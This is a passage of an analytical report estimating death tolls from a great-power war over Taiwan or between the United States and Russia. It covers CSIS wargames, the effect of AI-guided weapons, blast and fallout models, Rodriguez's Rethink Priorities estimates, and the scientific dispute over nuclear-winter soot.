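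CSIS later ran 26 games of a Chinese blockade for *Lights Out?* (Cancian and colleagues, 2025). The games covered up to 20 weeks and ranged from China boarding merchant ships to attacks on American bases in Japan. In an example from *Report Launch* (2025), CSIS's briefing on the results, China attacked ships near Taiwan while the United States escorted convoys. The two sides suffered thousands of casualties in total, and Taiwan and the United States together lost more than 100 merchant ships. In the five games that let players choose how far to escalate, some teams found a way out of the conflict and others escalated to a high level of violence.

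*If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer invasion that ends in a Chinese withdrawal after several months. Its loss figures are assumptions chosen to help analysts think through the consequences for China, not results from a wargame.

| | Military losses | Civilian losses |
|---|---|---|
| China | 100,000 | none given |
| Taiwan | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| United States | 5,000 | 1,000 |
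| Japan | 1,000 | 500 |

The scenario's losses total 207,500 people. It gives Taiwan's losses as "casualties," which normally include the wounded, and does not give the number of deaths among China's 100,000. If between a third and a half of the 207,500 died, as in most of the CSIS estimates, the toll would be about 70,000 to 100,000. If everyone counted died, it would be over 200,000.

### What short games leave out

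*The First Battle of the Next War* calls its casualty figures from the CSIS invasion games "a floor, not a ceiling," because the games end before the war would and leave out combat in the South China Sea. It says a full campaign would generally take months, with the heaviest ground fighting after the first three or four weeks.

Civilian deaths depend most on how early the war stops. In the first weeks, most of the targets are ships, airfields and troops on beaches. If Chinese forces broke out of their beachhead, they would have to fight through cities on an island of 23 million people. Even a successful defense leaves Taiwan without electricity and basic services. In the blockade study, if no imports got through, Taiwan would run out of coal in the ninth week and electricity production would fall to 20% of normal, enough only for emergency services. There would still be enough food after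 26 weeks, so the early deaths would come mainly from failures of medical care, clean water and refrigeration.

About 200,000 people die in Taiwan in a normal year. If the loss of services raised the death rate by half for six months (an invented figure), 50,000 more people would die, more than three times the battle deaths in the three-week games. People could also die far from Taiwan. Greitens and colleagues cite estimates of the economic cost ranging from at least $2 trillion for a limited conflict to around $10 trillion. Losses on that scale would raise food and fuel prices in poor countries, but the estimates measure lost output, not deaths.

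### Whether AI makes a war deadlier

AI could raise the toll by letting armed forces attack more targets. Officials estimated in 2025 that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides of the war in Ukraine. People steered most of these drones, so the number of trained pilots limited how many an army could use at once, and jamming the radio link could stop an attack. Software that steers a drone without a pilot or radio link removes both limits.

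Civilian deaths can rise even as targeting becomes more accurate, if the number of attacks grows faster than the accuracy. An air force that strikes 1,000 targets and picks the wrong one 2% of the time makes 20 mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but allows 10,000 strikes, the air force makes 100 mistakes. The American campaign against Iran in 2026, with its thousands of AI-selected targets, shows that this increase in scale is realistic.

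The rules that commanders set can affect the death toll more than the software does. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 that an AI system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said the army had permitted the killing of 15 to 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking suspect. The Israeli army disputed this account. If the officers were right, AI supplied far more targets than human analysts could have found, but people set the number of civilians who could be killed in each strike.

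Drones and AI-guided weapons could also reduce deaths. A guided drone can destroy a vehicle that might otherwise take dozens of artillery shells, some of which would land on homes. Uncrewed ships and aircraft can replace crewed ones, and an American aircraft carrier has about 5,000 people on board. Soldiers who know that drones will spot them spread out and avoid massed attacks. If AI-guided weapons favor the defender, as Fearon expects, an invasion might fail sooner or never begin.

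The war in Ukraine doesn't settle whether drones make war deadlier. Artillery caused most of the casualties there before drones did, so the 70% figure shows that one weapon replaced another, not that the war became deadlier. Even with drones, the front moved slowly, which prevented quick defeats but prolonged the killing. Drones have also made evacuating the wounded more dangerous, which undoes some of the progress in military medicine. A government that loses mostly machines may also be willing to fight longer.

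The evidence is too weak to justify a large adjustment for AI, up or down, to the estimated toll of a conventional war. A cautious estimate could leave the toll unchanged and then test what happens if it is half or twice as high. The length of the war and the number of countries involved could change the toll far more.

### How the toll grows in a longer war

*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) used yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 and found that a war's duration explains only about 15% of the variation in its size. Wars become very large mainly because the fighting intensifies. From one year to the next, deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold as to fall tenfold. Large civil wars tended to de-escalate, but wars between states carried a persistent risk of further escalation.

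Suppose the losses in the scenario by Greitens and colleagues occur over four months and include 70,000 to 200,000 deaths. A year of fighting at that rate would kill about 210,000 to 600,000 people. The toll after two years would depend mostly on what happened in the second:

| Intensity in the second year | Deaths over two years |
|---|---|
| Falls to a tenth | 230,000 to 660,000 |
| Stays the same | 420,000 to 1.2 million |
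| Rises tenfold | 2.3 to 6.6 million |

A tenfold rise would probably require the war to spread beyond Taiwan, or one side to begin bombing cities or cutting off food.

A conventional great-power war could kill a few thousand people if it ended within days, about 15,000 to 200,000 if it lasted weeks or months, and several hundred thousand to several million if it lasted years. 80,000 Hours similarly expects that the next great-power war would probably cause fewer than a million casualties. A repeat of the world wars would kill tens of millions, but nuclear powers probably could not fight such a war without using their nuclear weapons, because a government losing millions of its people would have a strong reason to use them.

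The average toll depends on how much weight that last possibility gets. In an invented example where 90% of conventional wars kill 100,000 people, 9% kill 3 million and 1% kill 50 million, the average is 860,000. If nuclear weapons made the largest of these wars impossible to fight conventionally, the average would fall to about 360,000.

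## Deaths from blast, fire and fallout

The only nuclear attacks in any war, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, killed somewhere between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of that year. Each attack used a single bomb. The Hiroshima bomb had the explosive power of about 15,000 tons of TNT, or 15 kilotons. Many American and Russian warheads today have an explosive power of several hundred kilotons, and a large war could involve thousands of them. Most estimates of direct deaths scale up from what happened in the two cities.

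### From targets to a death toll

Anyone estimating the toll has to choose the targets, decide how many warheads each side would use and how powerful they are, and work out what share would arrive. Some would be destroyed before launch, fail in flight or meet missile defenses. Each warhead that arrives kills people within some radius, so the remaining steps are to find that radius, count the people inside it and decide what fraction of them would die:

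deaths = N × s × πr² × d × f

N is the number of warheads, s the share that arrive, r the radius, d the number of people per square kilometer and f the fraction killed. The formula assumes that the circles don't overlap. The blast radius grows with the cube root of the yield because the energy spreads through a volume, so eight times the yield only doubles the radius and quadruples the area.

A Hiroshima-sized bomb exploded at the best height produces a pressure wave of at least 10 pounds per square inch, enough to wreck most buildings, out to 0.98 kilometers, according to *Chinese Nuclear Forces and U.S. Nuclear War Planning* (Kristensen, Norris and McKinzie, 2006). A 500-kiloton warhead, a typical Russian size, has 33 times the yield. The radius grows with the cube root of the yield, so it would be about 3.2 times as large, or 3.15 kilometers, and the circle would cover 31 square kilometers.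 Manhattan has about 28,000 residents per square kilometer, but part of a circle centered there would be river, so this estimate assumes an average of 20,000. That puts about 620,000 people inside. If 85% of them died, which is also an assumption, the toll would be about 530,000.

People outside the circle also die, from burns, fires and collapsing buildings. NUKEMAP, an online calculator by the historian Alex Wellerstein, includes these deaths. Rodriguez (2019), in *How many people would be killed as a direct result*, used it to estimate that a 500-kiloton warhead over New York would kill about 1.18 million people. The same warhead over Los Angeles, where people live much farther apart, would kill about 320,000.

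Kristensen and colleagues compared the Hiroshima bomb with the 4-megaton warhead (4,000 kilotons) that they assumed for China's largest missile, the DF-5A.

| | 15 kilotons | 4 megatons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of severe blast | 3 km² | 121 km² | 40 |
| Area of severe burns | 9 km² | 2,000 km² | about 220 |
| Area of significant initial radiation | 11 km² | 9 km² | 0.8 |
| Deaths in New York | 175,000–240,000 | 2.9–5.0 million | about 19 |
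| Deaths in Los Angeles | 33,000–58,000 | 2.8–3.0 million | about 65 |

Heat reaches much farther than blast as the yield grows, so fire probably matters more for large warheads than it did at Hiroshima. Kristensen and colleagues caution that firestorms from a multi-megaton explosion could do more damage than their model shows. Deaths rise more slowly with yield in New York than in Los Angeles because the small bomb already hits the most crowded part of New York.

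Splitting the same total yield among several warheads damages a larger area. Eight 500-kiloton warheads would cause severe blast over about twice the area of one 4-megaton warhead. A country that replaces a few huge warheads with many smaller ones may therefore lose total explosive power without losing much ability to kill.

### Fallout from attacks on missile silos

An explosion high above a city produces little local fallout because the fireball does not touch the ground. The radioactive material stays in very fine particles that drift for days or weeks and lose much of their radioactivity before they land. To destroy a hardened underground missile silo, an attacker usually has to explode the warhead at or near the surface. The fireball then sucks up soil, which mixes with the radioactive debris and falls back within a day or two, sometimes hundreds of kilometers downwind. Kristensen and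 colleagues estimate that a 455-kiloton warhead produces this kind of fallout if it explodes below 645 meters.

Fallout is most dangerous early on. Its intensity falls roughly with time to the power of −1.2, so it drops to a tenth of its one-hour level after seven hours and to a hundredth after two days. People who stay indoors for those two days avoid most of the danger. A dose of about 4 grays (joules of radiation energy per kilogram of body weight) kills half of those exposed, and 12 grays almost always kills. Someone who would absorb 12 grays outdoors would absorb 3 in a building that blocks three-quarters of the radiation, and would probably survive.

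Fallout deaths depend on the wind as well as on shelter. Scientific American's *Who Would Take the Brunt of an Attack* presents simulations of an attack on all 450 American missile silos with one 800-kiloton warhead each. Sébastien Philippe, a researcher at Princeton, and his colleagues ran the simulation with the actual weather for every day of 2021. Fallout killed 1.4 million people on average, and between 340,000 and 4.6 million depending on the day. These figures assume that people take shelter, and the toll could be twice as high if they don't. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, notes that the time of day, the season and the amount of warning would all affect how many people found shelter in time.

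The US Air Force has justified its missile silos partly as a "great sponge" that would absorb enemy warheads. This argument has some support, since 450 warheads exploding over American cities would kill far more than 1.4 million people. But if there were no silos to aim at, an attacker might use fewer warheads.

A strike on nuclear forces could also look like an attack on the population. A government that had just lost several million people to fallout might not care that the attacker had been aiming at missiles, and might retaliate against cities. In 1988, Frank von Hippel and colleagues wrote in the Scientific American article *Civilian Casualties from Counterforce Attacks* that civilian deaths from strikes on nuclear forces were largely neglected in the debate over nuclear policy.

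### Rodriguez's model of a US–Russia war

Rodriguez's model for the research group Rethink Priorities is the most detailed public attempt to average over the many forms that a war between Russia and NATO could take. It has six main parameters:

- each side's targeting strategy
- the number of military facilities each side attacks
- whether each side also attacks cities
- the number of cities attacked
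- the yield of the warheads
- the population of those cities

Rodriguez assumes that both sides would begin by targeting each other's nuclear forces. Rodriguez bases the death toll from an American attack on a 2001 study by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, which estimated that 1,289 warheads would kill 8 to 12 million people in such an attack. The toll from a Russian attack on the United States comes from a 1986 study, which estimated that 2,839 warheads would kill 13 to 34 million. Russia no longer deploys that many, so Rodriguez reduces the deaths in proportion to the number of warheads, then adds 22% for attacks on Britain and France.

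| | Russia attacks | United States attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from attacks on nuclear forces | 6–16 million | 4.9–14 million |
| Chance of also attacking cities | 41% | 27% |
| Average number of warheads used on cities | 230 | 280 |
| Deaths if it attacks cities | 48 million | 56 million |

The overall estimate is 51 million direct deaths, with a 90% interval from 30 to 75 million. Attacks on nuclear forces account for about 20 million of these, which would be the whole toll if neither side attacked cities. The possibility of attacks on cities accounts for the rest, and if both sides attacked cities, the total would be around 125 million. Because 51 million is an average over wars with and without such attacks, few of the wars in the model would kill close to that number.

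To estimate deaths in cities, Rodriguez uses work from 2007 by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon and colleagues, who calculated from the Hiroshima data how many people a 15-kiloton bomb would kill in each of the 50 most attractive targets in 13 countries. Fifty such bombs would kill about 4 million Americans. Rodriguez fitted a curve to these results and multiplied it by 6.4 to represent 500-kiloton warheads. The number of deaths from the warhead on the nth American city is then

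156,573 × e^(−0.0272n) × 6.4.

Deaths fall quickly as the attacker runs out of large cities. The formula gives these totals for an attack that uses one warhead per city:

| American cities attacked | Total deaths |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 million |
| 50 | 27 million |
| 100 | 34 million |
| 200 | 36 million |
| 600 | 36 million |

The figures for more than 50 cities are extrapolated from the curve. Using several warheads on each of the four largest cities adds about 11 million deaths, for a total of roughly 48 million.

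Rodriguez published an estimate of 35 million deaths, with an interval of 23 to 50 million. Rethink Priorities raised it to 51 million in December 2019 after readers pointed out problems. The original model left out most cases in which a side used many hundreds of warheads, and correcting this brought the figure to 38 million. Replacing a crude approximation of the formula for deaths in cities with the formula itself raised the figure to 46 million. Allowing for several warheads on the largest cities added the last 5 million.

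The model still seems to overestimate deaths from attacks on cities, because it puts the average number of warheads into its formula. Rodriguez gives a 50% chance that such an attack would use only about 7 warheads, a 14% chance of about 33, and a 36% chance of several hundred. The average is 230, which in the formula kills nearly as many people as 600 would, even though half of the attacks would be far smaller. Calculating the deaths for each size of attack and then averaging them lowers the toll of an attack on American cities from 48 million to about 23 million, and of an attack on Russian cities from 56 million to about 24 million. The total for the whole war falls from 51 million to about 36 million.

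Rodriguez estimates 88 million deaths in a more pessimistic version, where both sides attack only cities and each attack has a 75% chance of growing to full scale. Averaging the deaths instead of the warheads lowers this only to about 81 million, because most attacks in this version are large.

The main dispute is over how likely attacks on cities are. Rodriguez argues that both countries have good reasons to spare cities, mainly to protect their own. In 2013 the US government declared that it would not intentionally target civilians. Critics reply that government headquarters, ports and arms factories can count as military targets and are often in the middle of cities. A warhead aimed at the Kremlin, for example, would kill many people in Moscow. Rodriguez's estimates for attacks on nuclear forces are scaled from older studies that include military sites near big cities, but attacks on leaders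 or industry would add more deaths.

Experts also disagree about whether an attack on cities would stay small. In 2018, superforecasters gave an 84% chance that any nuclear attack by a state in the next few years would involve fewer than 10 detonations. Alan Robock, a climate scientist who studies nuclear winter, thinks it unlikely that two countries with huge arsenals would stop after a few detonations. The superforecasters were considering all nuclear-armed states, including those with few warheads, so their forecast is less informative about a war between the United States and Russia.

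### Plan A and the nuclear-winter scenarios

The Princeton Program on Science and Global Security's *Plan A* (2019) is a four-minute animated simulation of one such war. It begins with tactical nuclear weapons in Europe, escalates to attacks on nuclear forces, and ends with each side attacking the other's 30 largest cities with 5 to 10 warheads per city. The Washington Examiner's *Doomsday scenario* reports 91.5 million casualties in the simulation, with 34.1 million dead and 57.4 million injured. Most of the casualties come from the final attacks on cities.

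*Plan A* has fewer deaths than Rodriguez's average war, even though both sides attack cities, partly because it counts only people whom the explosions kill quickly and leaves out fallout and other long-term effects. News reports often quote the 90 million figure, which makes the simulation look much deadlier than Rodriguez's average war. Many of the injured would also die without treatment, since the attacks would destroy hospitals in the largest cities. If, for illustration, a quarter of the injured died, the toll would rise to about 48 million. Alexander Glaser, who helped develop the simulation, told the Princeton Alumni Weekly that it is not meant as a forecast.

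Research on nuclear winter uses much larger attacks on cities. In one common scenario, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each explode in the United States, Russia, China, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, directly killing 360 million people, or about 82,000 per warhead. In a scenario of war between India and Pakistan, 100 bombs of only 15 kilotons each kill 27 million people, or 270,000 per bomb, because the cities are so crowded and the attackers hit only the best targets. Scientists chose these scenarios to study the effects of smoke and do not claim that either is the most likely war.

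### A war between the United States and China

Competition over AI is more likely to bring the United States into conflict with China than with Russia, but there are fewer published estimates of deaths from a US–China nuclear exchange, and most consider an attack by one side at a time. Kristensen and colleagues simulated attacks by each country on the other in 2006, when China had about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States.

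In the study's main American attack, 20 warheads of 455 kilotons hit 20 Chinese silos and kill 3.5 million people. Fallout causes more than 98% of the casualties, since few people live near the silos. (The estimate averages cases with and without shelter. But if two-thirds of unsheltered casualties would die, as the study states, the average should be higher, about 6.5 million.) If the United States used 60 warheads, to cover decoys or ensure that each silo was destroyed, the toll would be 11 million. With 20 warheads of 100 kilotons, it would be 460,000. More accurate missiles could therefore save many lives by allowing smaller warheads to destroy the silos, although they might also make a first strike more tempting.

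In the Chinese attack, 20 four-megaton warheads explode over 20 American cities and kill 15.8 to 26.1 million people. With 250-kiloton warheads, which are closer to what newer Chinese missiles may carry, the toll is 3 to 6 million. Rodriguez's formula gives 15 million for 20 warheads of 500 kilotons. Doubling the yield should increase the affected area by only about 60%, so Rodriguez's estimate for the same attack would be roughly two to three times higher.

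Publicity for the study emphasized casualties, as it did for *Plan A*. *New Report*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, which co-published the study, gives 40 million casualties in the United States and 11 million in China. Both figures include the injured.

China has since built three large silo fields in its north and west, near Yumen, Hami and Ordos. *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks* (Philippe and Stepanov, 2023) simulates an American attack on the 270 silos identified by early 2022, with two 300-kiloton warheads for each silo. It counts only deaths from fallout and repeats the attack for every day of 2021. In the simulations, fallout killed an average of 4.6 million people in China with shelter and 18 million without it. On the worst day, it killed nearly 14 million even with shelter.

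Fallout from Ordos, some 700 kilometers west of Beijing, caused about 70% of the deaths. High-altitude winds there usually blow east, and in bad conditions about half of Beijing's 21 million people could die even if they had time to take shelter. Fallout also killed an average of about 15,000 people in North Korea, South Korea, Japan and Mongolia combined. The amount of radioactive material could be 0.3 to 2.4 times what Philippe and Stepanov assumed, depending on the warheads. Newer fuses that explode a warhead slightly above a silo might halve the fallout.

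These results suggest that a limited exchange, in which the United States attacked the silo fields and China answered with 20 warheads of 250 kilotons on American cities, would kill roughly 8 to 24 million people. An American attack on Chinese cities could raise the toll above 100 million. There is no recent estimate for such an attack, but in another India–Pakistan scenario, 250 warheads of 100 kilotons kill 127 million people.

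A nuclear war over Taiwan could also kill far fewer people. A warhead used against ships at sea might kill a few thousand sailors. Kristensen and colleagues mention limited strikes on Chinese forces near Taiwan and on American bases in the region, but do not calculate the deaths. An average toll for all nuclear wars has to include such cases and the demonstration shots considered in the Carnegie Endowment's workshops.

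### Why the totals differ

| Estimate | Warheads | Attacks on cities | What it counts | Direct deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kristensen and colleagues, US attack on China | 20 | No | Blast, and fallout deaths over weeks | 3.5 million |
| Philippe and Stepanov, US attack on China | 540 | No | Fallout deaths over weeks | 4.6 million with shelter, 18 million without |
| Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese attack on the US | 20 | Yes | Blast, heat and initial radiation | 3–6 million (250 kilotons), 15.8–26.1 million (4 megatons) |
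| *Plan A*, US–Russia | Over 1,000 | Yes | Deaths within hours, without fallout | 34 million |
| Rodriguez, US–Russia | Over 2,000 | In some cases | Blast and fallout | 51 million |
| Rodriguez, pessimistic version | Several hundred | Yes | Mainly blast | 88 million |
| Nuclear-winter scenario, seven countries | 4,400 | Yes | Mainly blast and fire | 360 million |

The death toll depends more on the targets than on the number of warheads. In these estimates, 540 warheads on remote Chinese silos kill about as many people as 20 slightly smaller ones on American cities, if people in China take shelter. Once both sides attack cities, the number of countries involved matters more than the number of extra warheads each side uses, because every additional country adds its largest cities to the targets.

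The length of time over which deaths are counted affects the toll most in attacks on missile silos. A count that stopped after a few hours would miss almost everyone killed by fallout, since radiation sickness often takes weeks to kill. Stopping early would matter less in attacks on cities, where the explosions kill most victims quickly, though untreated injuries would add many deaths over the following days and weeks.

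### What China's growing arsenal changes

China has about 620 warheads and could have up to 1,500 by 2035, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Its three new silo fields can hold up to 320 missiles, and the Federation of American Scientists says many of China's newer missiles will be able to carry several warheads each.

The growth of China's arsenal makes it less likely that an American first strike could prevent retaliation. Even in 2006, if a strike had destroyed 18 of China's 20 long-range missiles, the other two could have killed 6 to 8 million people in New York and Los Angeles. With several hundred warheads, China could lose a much larger share of its forces and still attack every large American city. The share that would survive is hard to estimate because China normally keeps most of its warheads in storage. Kristensen (2026) notes that American officials have privately suggested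 that China's missile submarines may carry nuclear weapons on patrol.

In American cities, deaths would rise more slowly than the number of warheads used. By Rodriguez's formula, 600 warheads on 600 cities would kill only about a third more people than 50 warheads on the 50 largest. Using several warheads on each of the four largest cities would add about 11 million deaths, but in most other large cities the first warhead would kill most of the people.

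The growth of China's nuclear arsenal could increase deaths in China itself. An American attack on that arsenal would once have required a few dozen warheads, but would now require hundreds. Washington may not know which silos contain missiles, so it would probably attack all of them. Hundreds of warheads would then explode upwind of some of China's most crowded provinces, where fallout could kill many people.

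With 1,500 warheads, China could also attack American nuclear forces, which its small 2006 arsenal could not seriously threaten. An attack on the 450 American silos would take at least 450 warheads and, if the yields matched those in Philippe's simulation, would kill an average of 1.4 million people. Fewer Americans would die if China used those warheads on silos instead of cities, but if it had enough for both, the fallout deaths would add to the deaths from the attacks on cities.

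## How much soot a nuclear war would put into the upper atmosphere

Most estimates of direct deaths in a nuclear war between the United States and Russia or China are in the tens of millions. A nuclear winter could raise the total to billions, but only if enough soot reached the upper atmosphere, and scientists disagree about whether it would. For the same hypothetical war between India and Pakistan, one group expects about 5 Tg (5 million tonnes) of soot to get that high and another expects almost none.

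### From a burning city to soot

Researchers can estimate soot from a nuclear war much as they estimate smoke from wildfires. The formula below adapts one in the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review of the science that the US Congress requested, and adds a last factor for height:

soot that stays up = area burned × fuel per area × share of fuel burned × soot per kilogram burned × share lifted high enough

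Suppose 100 Hiroshima-size bombs each burn 12 square kilometers of city, about the area of the Hiroshima firestorm. If every square meter holds 40 kilograms of fuel, the burned area holds 48 Tg. If half of that fuel burns and each kilogram burned gives off 8 grams of soot, the fires produce about 0.19 Tg of soot. If a quarter of the soot rises high enough to stay in the upper atmosphere, about 0.05 Tg remains there. The table changes one factor of this example at a time.

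| Factor | Example | Low value | Soot that stays up | High value | Soot that stays up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned per bomb | 12 km² | 3 km² | 0.01 Tg | 21 km² | 0.08 Tg |
| Fuel per square meter | 40 kg | 10 kg | 0.01 Tg | 160 kg | 0.19 Tg |
| Share of fuel burned | 50% | 19% | 0.02 Tg | 100% | 0.10 Tg |
| Soot per kilogram burned | 8 g | 1.4 g | 0.01 Tg | 20 g | 0.12 Tg |
| Share lifted high enough | 25% | 1% | 0.002 Tg | 80% | 0.15 Tg |

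The areas come from the fires at Nagasaki and Dresden. Burning buildings give off about 8 grams of soot per kilogram and burning garbage about 1.4 grams, while some studies of nuclear war assume 20 grams. Burning oil from the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill gave off a measured 39 to 53 grams per kilogram, so attacks on refineries and fuel depots could produce more soot than their area suggests.

The share of soot that reaches the upper atmosphere is the least certain factor. Satellite data from the Australian wildfires of 2019–20 implied that about 28% of the smoke particles reached the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. The National Academies put the uncertainty at 27 percentage points either way, which gives the table's 1%. The 80% comes from the assumption, used in studies of nuclear war, that rain would remove only a fifth of the soot on its way up.

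The amount of soot that stays in the upper atmosphere ranges from about 8 tonnes, with every factor at its low value, to 5.4 million tonnes, with every factor at its high value. Both extremes are more likely than they would be if the factors were independent, because a city with more fuel burns hotter and more completely, and its smoke rises higher.

Firestorms lift soot most effectively. In a firestorm, many fires merge under a single column of rising air that pulls in wind from all sides. According to research from the 1960s and 1970s, this requires at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square meter, half the buildings burning at once, wind below 3.6 meters per second and a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometers. Without these conditions, the wind may drive a moving front of flames called a conflagration, which usually leaves more fuel unburned. Hiroshima had a firestorm, but Nagasaki's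 fire covered only about a quarter as much area, probably because hills shielded parts of the city from the heat and there was less to burn.

The 40-kilogram threshold is weak evidence because it is only an estimate of the fuel per square meter in Hiroshima. Hamburg, which had a firestorm in 1943, held about 150 kilograms. American cities average only 14 to 21, although their commercial and industrial districts hold more. Nobody has measured the smoke from fires as large as those a nuclear war could start. SCOPE's *Physical and Atmospheric Effects*, an international study from the 1980s, warned that extrapolating from much smaller fires could cause considerable error.

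### Why soot lasts for years in the stratosphere

Weather happens in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, which is about 7 kilometers deep at the poles and up to 20 at the equator. Air there rises, cools and forms clouds, and rain washes particles out. Fresh soot repels water, but within a day or two it picks up coatings that make it easier for cloud droplets to capture. Most soot in the troposphere is gone within weeks.

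The stratosphere is too dry for rain to wash soot out. It also gets warmer with height, because ozone absorbs sunlight, and warm air lying over colder air hardly mixes with it. Soot can leave only by settling or by drifting down with a circulation that takes about three years to turn over. At ground-level pressure, a particle one micrometer across settles only about 3 meters a day in still air. The mass of volcanic particles in the stratosphere falls by about 63% every two years, leaving 8% after five years. In the troposphere, the layer below, where particles typically have a lifetime of one week, only about 1% would be left after a month.

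Soot can also rise on its own, because it absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. Smoke from the Australian fires climbed from 14 kilometers to about 30 this way, although only 2 to 2.5% of it was black carbon, the dark material that absorbs sunlight most strongly. Soot that a fire carries only as far as the upper troposphere may therefore still reach the stratosphere if rain doesn't remove it first.

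Some simulations of nuclear war treat the smoke as pure black carbon, but smoke from burning cities would also contain lighter organic particles, in unknown proportions. Pure black carbon would rise faster and stay up longer than real smoke, so the simulated cooling could last too long.

The amount of soot produced can be a poor guide to the danger because so much depends on how high the soot rises. Wildfires around the world emit an estimated 1.9 to 3.9 Tg of black carbon in an average year, not far below the amount in the India–Pakistan scenario, but most of it stays low and is spread over many months.

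### How much the soot would cool the Earth

Three amounts of soot recur in research on nuclear winter. The smallest, 5 Tg, comes from the India–Pakistan war with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. A larger war between the two countries, with 500 warheads of 100 kilotons, gives 47 Tg. The largest, 150 Tg, comes from the scenario with 4,400 warheads on cities in seven countries.

| Soot in the upper atmosphere | Approximate peak fall in global average temperature |
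|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 1 to 2°C |
| 47 Tg | 4 to 6°C |
| 150 Tg | 7 to 10°C |

The lower figures come mostly from simulations that Alan Robock of Rutgers University and his colleagues ran on a NASA climate model and published in 2007. Newer simulations use a more detailed model from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, in which the soot clears sooner but the Earth cools more in the first few years. Jehn (2026) writes in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* that cooling would begin within weeks, affect both hemispheres and be deepest two to three years after the war.

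Farmland would cool more than the global average, because land cools much faster than the ocean and the interiors of continents cool most. Rainfall would also decrease, since less water evaporates from a cooler surface. With 150 Tg of soot, summer temperatures would fall below freezing over much of the Northern Hemisphere. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) quotes research finding that a war between the United States and Russia could cool the Earth at least as much as the coldest part of the last Ice Age.

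Cooling rises more slowly than soot, because once smoke blocks most of the sunlight, more smoke has little left to block. The largest scenario has 30 times as much soot as the smallest but only about six times the cooling. An error of 5 Tg in the soot estimate therefore changes the predicted cooling far more for a small war than for a large one.

### The India–Pakistan dispute

In 2007 Robock, Brian Toon of the University of Colorado and their colleagues estimated that the war with 100 small bombs would put 5 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, studied the same war and found no significant global cooling.

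The two groups mostly agree on how soot in the upper atmosphere would affect the climate. When Reisner and colleagues put 5 Tg of soot directly into the upper troposphere of their climate model, they got cooling similar to Robock's. They also simulated the fires, which the earlier work had not done in detail. The simulated fires produced up to 3.7 Tg of soot, but nearly all of it stayed low enough for rain to remove.

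Much of the difference comes from the assumed amount of fuel in the cities. Toon and colleagues estimated 11 tonnes per person, which works out to about 165 kilograms per square meter in a district with 15,000 people per square kilometer. Los Alamos researchers assumed only about 10 kilograms per square meter, partly because Indian and Pakistani cities contain so much concrete.

The Los Alamos model produced almost as much soot from so little fuel only because it turned all the carbon that burned into soot. The National Academies equate this with 1,000 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, 50 times the rate that Toon and colleagues assumed in later work. At that lower rate, the Los Alamos fires would have produced about 0.07 Tg of soot.

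In 2019 Robock and colleagues objected that Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos had simulated an area with too little fuel for a firestorm, unlike the crowded city centers in the scenario. Reisner's group answered that Robock's group had made assumptions that were too pessimistic. The Los Alamos study also assumed a worst case for how much soot each kilogram of fuel would produce. That assumption makes up for the soot that more fuel would have added, but it doesn't account for the hotter fire, which would have lifted the soot higher.

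Surveys of real buildings suggest a fuel load between the two estimates. In the early 1990s, researchers in Kanpur, a large Indian city, found an average of 30 kilograms of fuel per square meter of floor in homes and 19 in offices. In a hypothetical district where three-story homes covered 40% of the ground, the homes would hold 36 kilograms per square meter of land. That is more than three times the Los Alamos figure and less than a quarter of the higher estimate of 165. Vehicles, shops and warehouses would add fuel, while collapsing concrete would bury some of it. The 36 kilograms is also close to the supposed threshold for a firestorm, so a modest difference in fuel or wind could determine whether one forms.

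A city's population only roughly indicates how much flammable material it contains. A 2021 study of Washington, DC, found between 3 and 38 tonnes of it per person, depending on land use.

### Later work on fires and smoke

At Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons-design laboratory, Wagman and colleagues (2020) tested how much the amount of fuel matters. In simulations with 160 kilograms of fuel per square meter, the most intense fires lifted enough smoke to affect the climate. With the Los Alamos figure of 10 kilograms, the soot stayed in the lower and middle troposphere, where rain removed it quickly, and the global effect disappeared. Whether these results support Robock's group or Los Alamos therefore depends on how much fuel the cities contain.

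Water vapor in a rising plume condenses and releases heat, which can push the smoke several kilometers higher. Tarshish and Romps (2022) found that firestorm plumes need this heat to reach the stratosphere, so a simulation in dry air would underestimate how high the soot rises. Strong winds keep the smoke lower by mixing cooler air into the plume.

Research on emissions suggests that fires would produce less soot. Toon and colleagues assume 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, which is more than 2.6 times the average for burning buildings and about 40 times the average for forest fires. But the building fires that researchers can measure are small, and a firestorm starved of oxygen might produce more soot. Since the dispute began, estimates of how much soot a fire makes have fallen, while the evidence that an intense fire could lift soot into the upper atmosphere has become stronger.

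Ross points out that university researchers have mostly warned of severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross argues that the laboratories benefit from a nuclear strategy that severe cooling would discredit, because even a successful first strike would then devastate the attacker. That is a reason to check the Los Alamos results carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, and the results from Livermore, another weapons laboratory, depended on the fuel.

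The Los Alamos results are hard to check because, according to Jehn, outside researchers can't easily get the data and code. The case for severe cooling comes mostly from a small number of researchers, and many of the studies use the same simulations. Studies that rely on the same estimate of soot don't independently confirm it.

### What the National Academies declined to estimate

The National Academies committee accepted that soot from large fires could cool the climate for years if enough of it reached the stratosphere, but it did not estimate how much would or side with either group. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Los Alamos and Livermore, paid for the study. The committee included a Livermore scientist and university experts on the atmosphere.

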